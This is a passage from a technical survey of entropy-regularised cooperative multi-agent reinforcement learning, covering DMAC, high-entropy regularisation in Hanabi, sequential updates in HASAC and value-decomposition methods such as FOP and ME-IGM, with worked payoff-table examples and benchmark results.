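where q_A and q_C are the partner's probabilities. The exponent is negative as long as the partner plays C less than five-eighths as often as A. From (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the odds therefore fall at every update, and the team ends at (A, A) for any ω. An entropy bonus could have got it out, because it pulls the agents back towards random play even when that costs reward. With DMAC the team gets all of the reward at the equilibrium it reaches, but less help in reaching a good one.

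Su and Lu added DMAC to five existing methods and tested them on a small game with several states and on battles in StarCraft. DMAC made learning faster and more stable and improved performance in most tasks. One of the five methods, FOP, already used an entropy bonus, so this direct comparison favours the divergence penalty over the bonus. The gains could come from smaller, steadier policy changes as well as from the unbiased objective, since other successful methods such as PPO also limit the size of each update.

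### Large entropy bonuses and unfamiliar partners

So far the agents have trained together. If they must also work with partners from another training run, a large entropy bonus has a further effect. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the problem with this shared payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
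|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Teams that train separately settle on action 1 or action 2 by chance. Each team earns 2 in self-play, when its members play together. In cross-play, when agents from different teams play together, they earn −2 whenever their conventions differ, and 0 on average. If all agents played action 3, they would earn 1 in both settings. In experiments on this game with different entropy weights α, agents stopped settling on action 1 or action 2 at an α between 1.0 and 1.2.

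They prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold entropy weight above which exact gradient learning, with a separate parameter for each action and history, reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. That policy treats interchangeable actions alike. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy gradient steps of finite size, but they found an error in that part of the proof and now state it as a conjecture.

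A high α leaves the agents playing many bad actions, so after training each agent switches to its most likely action, a step called greedification. The randomness the team needed in training then no longer lowers its payoff. In the payoff table with A, B and C, the average payoffs at α = 10, 15 and 20 are 16.5, 2.7 and −7.3. Greedification would raise all three to 20, because C is the most likely action in each case. At α = 5 it would give 5.

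The largest test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Each player learned with independent PPO, which uses only that player's observations. The table gives greedy scores for runs with a conventional entropy weight of 0.01 and a higher weight of 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
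|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The change in α barely lowered two-player self-play scores, and cross-play scores beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed for cross-play. Each figure comes from four or five training runs, but the differences in cross-play are far larger than the variation between runs. In the cooking game Overcooked, greedy cross-play could keep improving up to α = 0.5, while earlier work had used at most 0.1.

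These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two groups used entropy differently. Soft actor-critic counts future entropy in an action's value, whereas PPO only raises the entropy of the current choice, so its agents have no reason to seek out an idle state. Forkel and colleagues show that their theorem depends on this difference. They modify the small game so that a payoff of 2 leads to a second round in which each agent has ten actions, all with zero payoff. Under the full maximum-entropy objective, the entropy available in that round makes it attractive, so raising α strengthens the agents' incentive to agree on action 1 or action 2, and two incompatible solutions remain at every α.

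A PPO-style entropy bonus still fails when the good policy requires precise play during training. In another game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can take a penalty to show it to Bob, who earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also stop for a reward of 1. If the penalty is 3, agents with α between 8.1 and 8.5 learn to show the pet and guess, for a return of 7. If it is 8, the same plan returns 2 and is the best one that works with any partner. But at the α needed to remove private conventions, Bob guesses too randomly for Alice to risk the penalty, so she stops for the 1. In the memory card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was too high for the agents to learn anything useful.

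Greedification also requires the best action to be the most likely one. Chen and colleagues trained FOP on a game in which the team's reward is 8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Each agent learned to play A with a probability of only 0.21, so choosing the most likely action would give 0. This is another case of relative overgeneralization, and more entropy makes it worse.

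*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tried the high-entropy recipe on other tasks, with weaker results. In a card alignment game, the gap between greedy self-play and cross-play remained even at an entropy weight of 100,000. In a second task, the two scores were close at several weights, but self-play always scored higher. In OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game, cross-play caught up only after self-play had become much worse. At extreme weights, all the action probabilities are nearly equal, so the most likely action is probably determined by small errors in the neural network, which differ from run to run.

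## Updating the agents one after another

A low entropy weight lets agents coordinate, but it also makes each agent react sharply to its partners. If all the agents update at once, each adapts to behaviour that the others are abandoning. Updating them in turn avoids this problem and is the main idea behind HASAC, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues trained on the payoff table.

### Two agents that swap for ever

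Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, worked out exactly what KL updates do in this game. Their subject was a pair of interacting magnetic spins, the smallest case of the Ising model in physics, but the calculation is the same. If one agent plays left with probability q, the other's best reply is to play left with probability

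1/(1 + exp( −2(2q − 1)/α )).

When α is at least 1, both agents end up choosing at random and match half the time, whether they update together or in turn. When α is below 1, the team can settle on a shared preference for left or right, but simultaneous updates can fail to reach one, for example when α = 5/6 and agent 1 starts by playing left with probability 0.3 and agent 2 with probability 0.7.

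Simultaneous updates move agent 1's probability of left to 0.72 and agent 2's to 0.28, so the agents have swapped sides. They swap again in every later round, with one probability approaching 0.83 and the other 0.17. They then match only 28% of the time, and the entropy objective F has fallen from 0.86 to 0.33. When the agents take turns, agent 1 moves to 0.72 first. Agent 2 now faces a partner that favours left, so it moves to 0.74 instead of 0.28. Both end at 0.83, where they match 72% of the time and F is 1.20.

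When two agents update simultaneously, their policies form two separate chains of alternating replies. In one chain, agent 1's policy in round two is a reply to agent 2's policy in round one, which was a reply to agent 1's starting policy. The other chain begins with agent 2's starting policy. Each chain settles down, but the two can settle on different conventions, as they do from half of all starting points in this game. The same thing happens in the payoff table when one agent starts near A and the other near C.

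Plummer and colleagues proved that updating the agents in turn never cycles in this game at any α. The convention the team reaches depends only on the second agent's starting policy, because the agent that moves first overwrites its own. *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) compares sequential and parallel updates on larger problems and notes that sequential updates are typically slower but may be more stable.

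Cen and colleagues proved that F also does not fall when the agents update simultaneously, if the steps are small enough. According to Liu and colleagues, CoPPO, another multi-agent version of PPO, also guarantees improvement with simultaneous updates.

### Advantages, one agent at a time

Earlier methods updated agents in turn without an entropy bonus. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the idea with a game in which two agents choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they differ, 0 if both play 0 and −1 if both play 1. If each agent plays 0 more than 60% of the time, each does better by switching to 1. If both switch at once, they get −1, but if one switches first, the other's best reply is 0 and they get 2.

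When agents take gradient steps simultaneously, whether the payoff falls depends on the step size. In another of their games, two agents each pick a number, and the payoff is the product of the numbers. If the agents start at 1 and −1, a simultaneous gradient step raises the payoff when the step size is below 2 and lowers it above 2.

Their theory rests on a way of splitting the advantage of a joint action, which is the amount by which its value exceeds the team's average. For two agents,

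A(a¹, a²) = [ Q¹(a¹) − V ] + [ Q(a¹, a²) − Q¹(a¹) ],

where V is the average payoff and Q¹(a¹) is the average payoff when agent 1 plays a¹ and agent 2 follows its current policy. The first bracket is agent 1's contribution, and the second is agent 2's contribution given what agent 1 did. In the payoff table, suppose both agents play A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so that V is −8.2. If agent 1 plays C, the average drops to −12, a contribution of −3.8. If agent 2 then also plays C, the payoff rises from −12 to 20, a contribution of 32. The total of 28.2 is the advantage of (C, C). The split holds for any number of agents in any order, and it requires no assumption about the form of Q.

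Zhong and colleagues use it to bound the effect of a full round of agent updates. The new return is at least the old return plus one term per agent. That term is the agent's expected contribution, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus C times the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its old policy, so if each one maximises its own term, the return never falls. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, C is almost 40,000 times the largest advantage, so the agents could barely change their policies. Practical methods therefore use looser limits. HATRPO caps the average KL divergence of each update, and HAPPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities.

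Updating agents one at a time works only if they have separate networks, since changing a shared network changes every agent at once. Sharing a network is common because it lets all agents learn from the same data, but it can also limit their performance. For example, two agents that must choose different actions succeed at most half the time if they follow the same policy and their inputs don't distinguish them.

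### One sweep of soft policy iteration

HASAC approximates an exact procedure called heterogeneous-agent soft policy iteration. Each round has three steps.

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current joint policy by repeated backups, counting the sum of the agents' entropies as the bonus.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Go through the agents in that order and replace each one's policy with its best reply to the others' latest policies.

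Number the agents in the order drawn. Agent m then solves, in every state,

πᵐ_new = the πᵐ that minimises KL( πᵐ(· | s) ‖ exp( Qᵐ(s, ·)/α )/Zᵐ ),

where Qᵐ(s, aᵐ) is the average of Q(s, a) over the other agents' actions. Agents 1 to m − 1 draw their actions from their new policies, and agents m + 1 to n from their old ones. The minimum is the Boltzmann distribution over Qᵐ. Q itself stays fixed during the sweep, so it describes a future in which everybody follows the old joint policy. The team recomputes it only after all the agents have moved.

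In the neural-network version, the team stores its experience in a buffer and trains two central critics on samples from it. For a stored step with reward r and next state s′, both critics move towards

r + γ ( min Q(s′, a′) − α Σᵢ log πⁱ(a′ⁱ | o′ⁱ) ),

where the current policies supply the next joint action a′ from the next observations o′. The minimum is over slowly updated copies of the two critics, which counteracts the tendency of a single critic to overestimate. The algorithm then draws a random order, and agent m takes a few gradient steps on

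E[ α log πᵐ(aᵐ | oᵐ) − min Q(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) ].

This is the ordinary KL loss for a team, except that the actions of agents 1 to m − 1 come from networks already updated in this sweep. HAPPO learns from actions that the old policies chose, so it gets the same effect by multiplying each recorded advantage by the ratio of the earlier agents' new to old probabilities. Agents that take turns can't share one parallel update, but Zhong and colleagues measured the extra computing time for their own methods and concluded that it need not be a concern.

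### One sweep does not find the closest product policy

In their Proposition 1, Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that, after a single sweep, the agents' joint policy is the product policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from exp(Q/α)/Z. If this were true, soft actor-critic's guarantee of reaching the best allowed policy would extend to teams, and neither the starting policies nor the order in which the agents update would matter.

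The payoff table is a counterexample. It has only one state, so Q is the payoff and the target never changes. At α = 5, if both agents start at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), one sweep reduces their KL divergence from the target from 3.91 to 3.67 nats. The best product policy, near (C, C), has a divergence of only 0.17 nats. More sweeps take the team to the equilibrium near (A, A), where the divergence is 3.14 nats. Liu and colleagues' exact calculation ends at the same equilibrium.

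In their proof, Liu and colleagues try to derive a contradiction from a rival joint policy that scores higher than the new one. Each agent's new policy is its best reply, so it scores at least as well as that agent's rival policy when the agents before it play their new policies. They add up these inequalities and use the split of the advantage to turn each side into the score of a joint policy. This works for the new policy. For the rival, the split requires the agents before agent m to play their rival policies, but in the inequality they play their new ones. The last line of the proof treats these two cases as equal.

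Suppose the rival team always plays (C, C), and measure scores relative to the old average payoff of −8.2. Agent 1's switch to C contributes −3.8, as before. The proof then evaluates agent 2's C against agent 1's new policy, which plays A 71% of the time, and this gives a contribution of −5.7. The two add up to −9.5, and the new team's score of 10.7, including its entropy bonus, is higher. But the rival's true score is 28.2, because agent 2's C contributes 32 when agent 1 also plays C.

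Liu and colleagues kept the proposition in the ICLR 2024 version of their paper. A sweep cannot achieve the result stated in the proposition because each agent sees only the other agents' average behaviour. To move from (A, A) to (C, C), both agents would have to change together.

### Always upwards, sometimes to a poor equilibrium

The proof does hold when the new joint policy is compared with the team's old one. An agent that keeps its old policy contributes nothing on average, whatever the agents before it do, so it makes no difference whether they use their old policies or their new ones. A sweep therefore never lowers the team's score under the current Q. As in single-agent soft actor-critic, this ensures that no soft Q-value falls.

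Rewards and entropies are bounded, so the values converge. At a limit point, each agent's policy is already its best reply to the others, so the point is a quantal response equilibrium. These results hold if every agent sees the full state and the updates are exact.

In Theorem 2, Liu and colleagues call the limit "the" QRE, although there can be several. In the payoff table at α = 5, both the poor equilibrium near (A, A) and the good one near (C, C) satisfy the guarantee.

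The random update order can determine which equilibrium the team reaches. Suppose that at α = 5 agent 1 starts with its policy from the equilibrium near (A, A), and agent 2 with its policy from the one near (C, C). If agent 1 updates first, it adopts agent 2's policy and the team ends up near (C, C). If agent 2 updates first, the team ends up near (A, A).

### Drifts and neighbourhoods

Exact best replies can be too large a step when the critic is inaccurate. Liu and colleagues therefore generalise the sweep into a template, maximum entropy heterogeneous-agent mirror learning. Agent m chooses the policy that maximises

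E[ Qᵐ(s, aᵐ) − α log πᵐ(aᵐ | s) − Dᵐ(πᵐ | s) ]

within a neighbourhood of its old policy. The average is over actions from πᵐ and over states from a distribution that the designer chooses. Dᵐ, the drift, is a penalty for moving. It must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero at the old policy. The neighbourhood must contain every policy within some small distance of the old one.

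These conditions prevent the drift penalty from keeping an agent at a policy it could improve. If an agent has a better reply, a small step of size ε towards it gains an amount proportional to ε. The penalty has zero gradient at the old policy, so for a small enough step it is smaller than the gain. An agent therefore stops changing its policy only when it already plays its best reply. Liu and colleagues prove that any method of this form never lowers the entropy objective and that all its limit points are quantal response equilibria. The proof compares each new policy only with the old one, so it does not depend on Proposition 1.

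Exact soft policy iteration is the case with no drift and an unrestricted neighbourhood. Setting α to zero gives the earlier template of *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022), which produces sequences of policies whose limit points are Nash equilibria. HATRPO fits that template with zero drift and a neighbourhood defined by KL divergence, while HAPPO's clipping acts as a drift. Liu and colleagues tested only HASAC and left the search for useful drifts to future work.

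Other methods also update the agents in turn but change the critics or the policies. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent several critics that evaluate groups of different sizes. An agent learns from its critics from the smallest group to the largest before the next agent starts. With a single central critic, the method reduces to HASAC. *Heterogeneous Agent Q-Weighted Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2026) combines turn-taking and entropy regularisation with policies whose action distributions can have several peaks.

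### Results on six benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared HASAC with other methods on six benchmarks, using at least four random seeds per algorithm. By their count, it did best among multi-agent policy-gradient methods on 31 of 35 tasks. That count excludes QMIX, a value-based method they also ran on StarCraft. There, each team fights the game's built-in opponent, and the table gives the median percentage of battles won after 10 to 40 million training steps. The numbers in a map's name are the units on each side, so 5m_vs_6m has five marines against six.

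| Map | HASAC | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 97.5 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| 3s5z | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 89.8 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95.0 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 95.3 |
| MMM2 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.5 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| corridor | 90.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
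| 6h_vs_8z | 95.0 | 85.0 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 7.0 |

HASAC has the highest median on five maps, including a tie with HATRPO on MMM2. Its lead on 6h_vs_8z is large compared with the spread between runs, which is about 3 points for HASAC and 2 for MAPPO. On corridor it trails both MAPPO and HAPPO, and its runs vary by about 11 points. FOP, an earlier maximum-entropy method, won no battles on three of the hardest maps, but Liu and colleagues copied its scores from the FOP paper instead of running it. HASAC later scored poorly on SMACv2, a successor to this benchmark that uses randomised battles.

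HASAC's clearest gains came on tasks with simulated robot hands. On the three hardest of the nine tasks, which involve catching and lifting objects, it outperformed every rival by a wide margin, while HAPPO, MAPPO and PPO learned nothing useful within 10 million steps. The step limit puts those three at a disadvantage because they need fresh data for each update, whereas HASAC reuses stored experience. HATD3 is a fairer comparison because it also reuses experience and updates agents in turn, but its policies are deterministic, with random noise added for exploration. It learned on these tasks, but its results varied a lot between runs and it settled on worse solutions than HASAC.

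HASAC also learned faster and reached higher rewards than HATD3, HAPPO and MAPPO on ten tasks in which each agent controls part of one simulated robot, such as a leg. The tuning on these tasks favoured HASAC, because Liu and colleagues set its learning rate separately for each robot and chose between a fixed α of 0.2 and automatic tuning, but used one learning rate and one noise level for HATD3 throughout. In two football exercises, MAPPO and HAPPO levelled off at a win rate of about 80%, and HASAC went higher.

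To test whether random policies were responsible, Liu and colleagues built a variant of HASAC with deterministic policies, fixed exploration noise and no entropy bonus. On a four-agent version of the Ant robot, it got lower rewards than HASAC, and its results varied far more from run to run. The test covers only one task, and it can't separate the effects of the objective and the exploration because the variant changes both. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (November 2026) still uses HASAC as a baseline.

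### How much the turn-taking contributes

Liu and colleagues also trained MASAC, a version of HASAC that updates all agents simultaneously, on the nine robot-hand tasks with the same settings. The table gives average final scores.

| Task | In turn (HASAC) | Simultaneous (MASAC) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch Abreast | 45.9 | 36.4 | 26% |
| Two Catch Underarm | 20.6 | 17.2 | 20% |
| Door Open Inward | 475.6 | 428.8 | 11% |
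| Pen | 181.5 | 163.8 | 11% |
| Catch Over to Underarm | 28.7 | 27.0 | 6% |
| Lift Underarm | 361.0 | 345.0 | 5% |
| Door Open Outward | 542.1 | 528.1 | 3% |
| Hand Over | 31.1 | 30.5 | 2% |
| Door Close Inward | 429.8 | 425.9 | 1% |

Updating the agents in turn gives better results on all nine tasks, which would be unlikely if the turn-taking made no difference. But the typical gain is modest, and on five tasks the gain is smaller than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. The comparison also used HASAC's own settings, and MASAC might have done better with different ones.

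The theory gives reason to expect a modest gain. In the left-or-right game, the agents swap endlessly because they make exact best replies at a low α. Neural networks, by contrast, change only a little at each update, and small simultaneous steps are safe. Taking turns should matter most when the steps are large or the partners' actions interact strongly. Consistent with this, the two biggest gains are on catching tasks, where timing between the hands is critical.

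Randomizing the update order seems to matter as well. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares HATRPO with a version that updates agents in the same order throughout training, on two simulated robots with two and six agents. The fixed order led to worse final performance, especially with six agents.

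## Splitting the team's value among the agents

In HASAC, one critic scores whole joint actions, and each agent has to average that score over its partners' behaviour to judge its own action. Value decomposition builds the critic from parts instead. Each agent i has its own value function qᵢ, which depends only on its own action and observations, and a mixing function combines the parts into an estimate of the joint value Q. During training the team fits all the parts to the shared reward. Afterwards each agent plays the action with its highest qᵢ. (These learned parts differ from Qⁱ, the average payoff against the current partners.)

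### Individual-Global-Max

The agents' separate choices are safe only if their individually best actions together form the best joint action:

argmax Q(a) = ( argmax q₁(a¹), …, argmax qₙ(aⁿ) ).

This is the Individual-Global-Max condition, or IGM. It replaces one search over mⁿ joint actions with n searches over m actions each.

*Value Functions Factorization with Latent State Information Sharing* (Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) describes three common ways to guarantee that the agents' individual best actions form the best joint action. VDN (value-decomposition networks) makes the joint value Q the sum of the agents' values qᵢ. QMIX allows any mixing function that increases in every qᵢ. QPLEX multiplies each agent's advantage, which is qᵢ minus that agent's highest value, by a positive weight that can depend on the whole joint action. The advantages are all zero when every agent plays its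 best action, and the weights can freely set how far any other joint action falls below that, so QPLEX can represent any payoffs that have a single best joint action.

The payoff table with 5, 10 and 20 on the diagonal satisfies IGM, because both agents can give C their highest value. But QMIX can't represent it, because an increasing mixing function has to rank agent 1's actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does. In the table, A is better than C by 25 when agent 2 plays A, but C is better by 40 when agent 2 plays C.

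IGM itself can fail when joint actions tie for the highest reward. If (B, B) also had a reward of 20, each agent would have to value B and C equally, and IGM would then count (B, C), which has a reward of −20, among the best joint actions. AIhub's *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL* (2022) points out that policy gradient methods with individual policies can still converge to an optimal policy where value decomposition does not.

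### FOP and a stronger condition

IGM concerns only the best action, but a team with an entropy bonus needs a whole probability distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FOP*, proposed splitting the soft optimal joint policy itself into one policy per agent. They assume that π\* is a product policy, a condition called Individual-Global-Optimal, or IGO:

π\*(a | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | s).

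Each agent's policy is a Boltzmann distribution over its own values, with its own entropy weight αᵢ:

πⁱ(aⁱ | s) = exp( (qᵢ(s, aⁱ) − vᵢ(s))/αᵢ ),  vᵢ(s) = αᵢ log Σ exp( qᵢ(s, aⁱ)/αᵢ ).

Take logarithms of both sides of the IGO equation. The left becomes (Q − V)/α and the right becomes the sum of the (qᵢ − vᵢ)/αᵢ. Multiplying by α gives

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ (α/αᵢ) ( qᵢ(s, aⁱ) − vᵢ(s) ) + V(s).

Each αᵢ only sets the scale of agent i's values, since multiplying qᵢ and αᵢ by the same number changes neither the policy nor Q.

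Every term on the right depends on at most one agent's action, so under IGO the soft Q-value is a sum of one term per agent. Conversely, if Q is such a sum, exp(Q/α) is a product of one factor per agent, and scaling each factor so that it sums to 1 gives a product policy, which satisfies IGO.

The payoff table fails this condition at every α, because 5 + 20 differs from −20 − 20. It would meet the condition if each agent's choice added its own 5, 10 or 20 regardless of what the partner chose. Over several steps, even additive rewards aren't enough, because Q includes the value of later steps. If two robots must both push a door to reach the next room, the value of one robot's pushing depends on whether the other pushes too.

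### What the proof of optimality covers

Zhang and colleagues state that FOP's individual policies converge to the global optimum. In *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) state explicitly that the proof requires IGO. Lu also co-wrote the FOP paper.

This restricts the theorem to games without most of the difficulties of teamwork. Suppose Q is a sum of terms fᵢ(aⁱ) in a game with one state. Agent i's average payoff is then fᵢ(aⁱ) plus a constant, whatever its partners do, so its best reply is the same against every partner and equals its part of π\*. One update per agent reaches the optimum, even if all the agents update at once. Such a game has a single quantal response equilibrium, so the agents can't get stuck in a poor one like (A, A). In games with many states the agents still have to learn the values. The proof covers that, but it doesn't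 cover games in which one agent's best action depends on another's.

Wang and colleagues built a task of that second kind. Two agents steer a point towards any of four equally good goals, and the point moves only when both pick the same direction. A central controller learned to reach all four goals, as a single agent does with soft Q-learning, but FOP struggled to learn any meaningful behaviour. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

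### Training FOP

FOP alternates between fitting a critic and improving the policies. Wang and colleagues, who extend FOP, use these two updates for the independent agents in their own version:

1. Move the mixed value Q(s, a) towards r + γ ( Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ), using stored experience for the transition.
2. Change each agent's policy to lower E[ αᵢ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s) − qᵢ(s, aⁱ) ], which reduces its KL divergence from the Boltzmann distribution over its own qᵢ.

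The second update is the ordinary KL loss, except that each agent uses only its own part of the joint critic, qᵢ, instead of the whole critic as in HASAC. Partners still influence the outcome through the mixing function, which determines how the shared reward affects each qᵢ.

According to *ME-IGM* (Chen et al.), FOP's mixing network resembles QPLEX's. If its weights can vary with the joint action, as QPLEX's do, the critic can fit payoffs that aren't additive. But the formula above requires α/αᵢ to be the same for every joint action, so the proof doesn't cover the games where varying weights improve the fit, and the product of the agents' policies may not equal π\* in those games.

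Zhang and colleagues report that FOP found the global optimum in a well-known matrix game and in a differential game, where agents choose continuous actions. They also found that it did substantially better on a set of StarCraft tasks than the leading methods that decompose a value function or a critic.

*Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), by a separate group, reports less success with FOP. In one game, the payoff is 15 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 10 otherwise. FOP settled on (C, C), which pays 10, and its critic valued (A, A) at 9.1 instead of 15. In a differential game with one peak that pays 0 and another that pays 5, FOP went to the one that pays 0.

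These tests were unfavourable to FOP in two ways. The group showed the worst of five runs, which tells us that FOP can fail but not how often. They also changed the shapes of the peaks in the games, and the reward in their version rises towards the worse peak over about 91% of the joint action space, compared with 79% in Wei and colleagues' version. Their own method, MAPPG, solved both games and beat FOP on eight StarCraft maps.

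Soft actor-critic methods can also use decomposition without the IGO assumption. Pu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Soft Actor-Critic Method for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined a decomposed Q-network with a stochastic policy for each agent. Their method can optionally compare each action's value with a counterfactual baseline to estimate that agent's contribution. On StarCraft, it clearly beat COMA, an earlier policy gradient method, and was competitive with QMIX on most maps. It did well on maps with many available actions, such as MMM2. Zhou and colleagues describe such methods' gains over QMIX as limited.

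### Policies that disagree with their own values

Chen and colleagues' ME-IGM addresses a different problem. A method can satisfy IGM in its values and still play badly, because nothing forces each agent's policy to agree with its qᵢ. An exact minimiser of FOP's policy loss would rank actions just as qᵢ does, but a separate policy network trained by gradient descent may not. If the network gives its highest probability to an action that doesn't have the highest qᵢ, the team's greedy joint action no longer has the highest Q. Chen and colleagues compared the value of the joint actions FOP's policies chose with the highest value its critic assigned to any joint action on a StarCraft task with five units a side. The gap, averaged over five runs, was significant.

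Their solution removes the separate policy network. Each agent's action scores, or logits, are a transformed copy of its values:

OPT(qᵢ, s) = W₂ σ( W₁ qᵢ + b₁ ) + b₂,

where σ is an increasing function, and a small network computes the weights and offsets from the state s. No weight may be negative, so the output ranks the actions in the same order as qᵢ. If an agent values A, B and C at 1, 2 and 4, the transformation can turn these into 0, 1 and 9, which makes the agent nearly deterministic, or into 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which makes it nearly random. It can't put A above C.

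During training the agents draw actions from

πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ, s) ∝ exp( OPT(qᵢ, s)/α ),

and the team tunes α towards an entropy target. This policy uses the full state, which the agents can't see once training is over, but at that point each agent just plays the action with its highest qᵢ. The randomness therefore serves only exploration, as it does when Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi players switch to their most likely action.

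The critic can use any mixing function that satisfies IGM. Chen and colleagues tried QMIX's and QPLEX's and named the results ME-QMIX and ME-QPLEX.

### The loss and the error bound

If the joint value were exactly the sum of the transformed parts, these policies would be the exact minimisers of KL(π ‖ exp(Q/α)/Z). In general it isn't, so ME-IGM trains the transformation to make the sum as close as possible:

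E[ ( Σᵢ OPT(qᵢ, s) − Q(s, a) )² ].

ME-IGM thus uses FOP's assumption only as an approximation. The sum has the additive form that IGO requires, but ME-IGM uses it only to shape the exploring policies, and Q itself has to satisfy only IGM.

Chen and colleagues bound the damage from this approximation. After one policy update, no soft Q-value falls by more than

γ/(1 − γ) × E[ C √( 2 KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ) ],

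where C is the largest gap, over all joint actions, between the true soft value and the sum. With a gap of zero, this is the usual guarantee that values never fall.

In the payoff table, the constant C can't be small. Any additive function gives (B, B) and (C, C) the same total value as (B, C) and (C, B), but the payoffs total 30 for the first pair and −40 for the second. The errors on these four entries have to account for the difference of 70, so at least one of them is 17.5 or more. If the team plays the table repeatedly with γ = 0.9, the bound allows an update that moves the policy by only 0.01 nats to lower a value by 22, compared with a best possible return of 200.

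Chen and colleagues also argue that the method converges to the optimal value, because the squared gap fell by three orders of magnitude during training. But the training loss averages over the joint actions that the agents play, while C is a maximum over all joint actions. If a team always plays the same joint action, an additive function can match that action's value exactly, however badly it fits the others, so a small measured gap may only mean that the team has stopped exploring.

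### A game that pays 8, −12 or 0

Chen and colleagues tested ME-QMIX on the game in which FOP's agents learned to avoid A. The team's reward is 8 if both agents play A and −12 if only one does. An agent's expected reward is higher for A than for B or C only if its partner plays A more than 37.5% of the time. The table shows what each method had learned after 10,000 steps.

| | Each agent's probability of A | Learned value of (A, A) | Learned value of (B, B) |
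|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | | 8 | 0 |
| FOP | 0.21 | 8 | 0 |
| QMIX | only by random exploration | −8.5 | 0.2 |
| ME-QMIX | 1.00 | 8 | −28 |

FOP learned every payoff correctly, which no additive critic could do, so its mixing network must be more flexible than the IGO formula. But its agents still preferred B and C. Zhang and colleagues claim that FOP reaches the optimum in "the well-known matrix game", which is probably this one. The two groups may have used different entropy weights or training lengths, but the retest at least shows that FOP doesn't reach the optimum reliably.

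The figure of 0.21 has a simple interpretation. If both agents play A with probability p and split the rest evenly between B and C, they are at a quantal response equilibrium when

2p/(1 − p) = exp( (32p − 12)/α ).

With p = 0.21, this gives α ≈ 8.4. It is the only equilibrium at that weight, because an equilibrium in which both agents favour A exists only for α below about 6.75. Agents that start from random play and use best replies miss that equilibrium even when it exists, because A looks worse than B at every α when the partner plays A a third of the time. The match is only suggestive, because every p between 0 and 1/3 corresponds to some α.

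FOP is supposed to recover each agent's part of π\*, which would look different. At α = 8.4, (A, A) is the most likely joint action under π\*, and each agent's marginal probabilities are 0.41 for A and 0.30 each for B and C. If each agent played its most likely action under those marginals, they would choose (A, A).

ME-QMIX found the best joint action, but the transformation doesn't fully explain this, since it only copies the ranking in qᵢ, and plain QMIX ranked A last. A mixing function that increases in every qᵢ can fit this game in two ways. If both agents rank A last, the best fit gives −8 to every joint action that includes A and 0 to the rest, close to what QMIX learned. If both rank A first, the best fit gives 8 to (A, A) and −6 to everything else. With all nine joint actions equally common in the data, the total squared errors are 320 and 288, so ranking A first fits slightly better,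 and its advantage grows as the agents play (A, A) more often. Which fit training finds depends on the initial networks and on how the agents explore. ME-QMIX's values suggest that its agents soon concentrated on (A, A), where the estimate is exact, and rarely corrected the estimate for (B, B).

### StarCraft with randomised battles

SMACv2 varies the units and starting positions between battles, so a team can't memorise one sequence of moves. Chen and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps on 15 scenarios. The table gives the average win rate on six of them. Protoss, Terran and Zerg are the game's three armies.

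| Scenario | ME-QMIX | ME-QPLEX | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | FOP | HASAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 75.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 37.8 | 22.9 |
| Terran, 5 vs 5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 37.9 |
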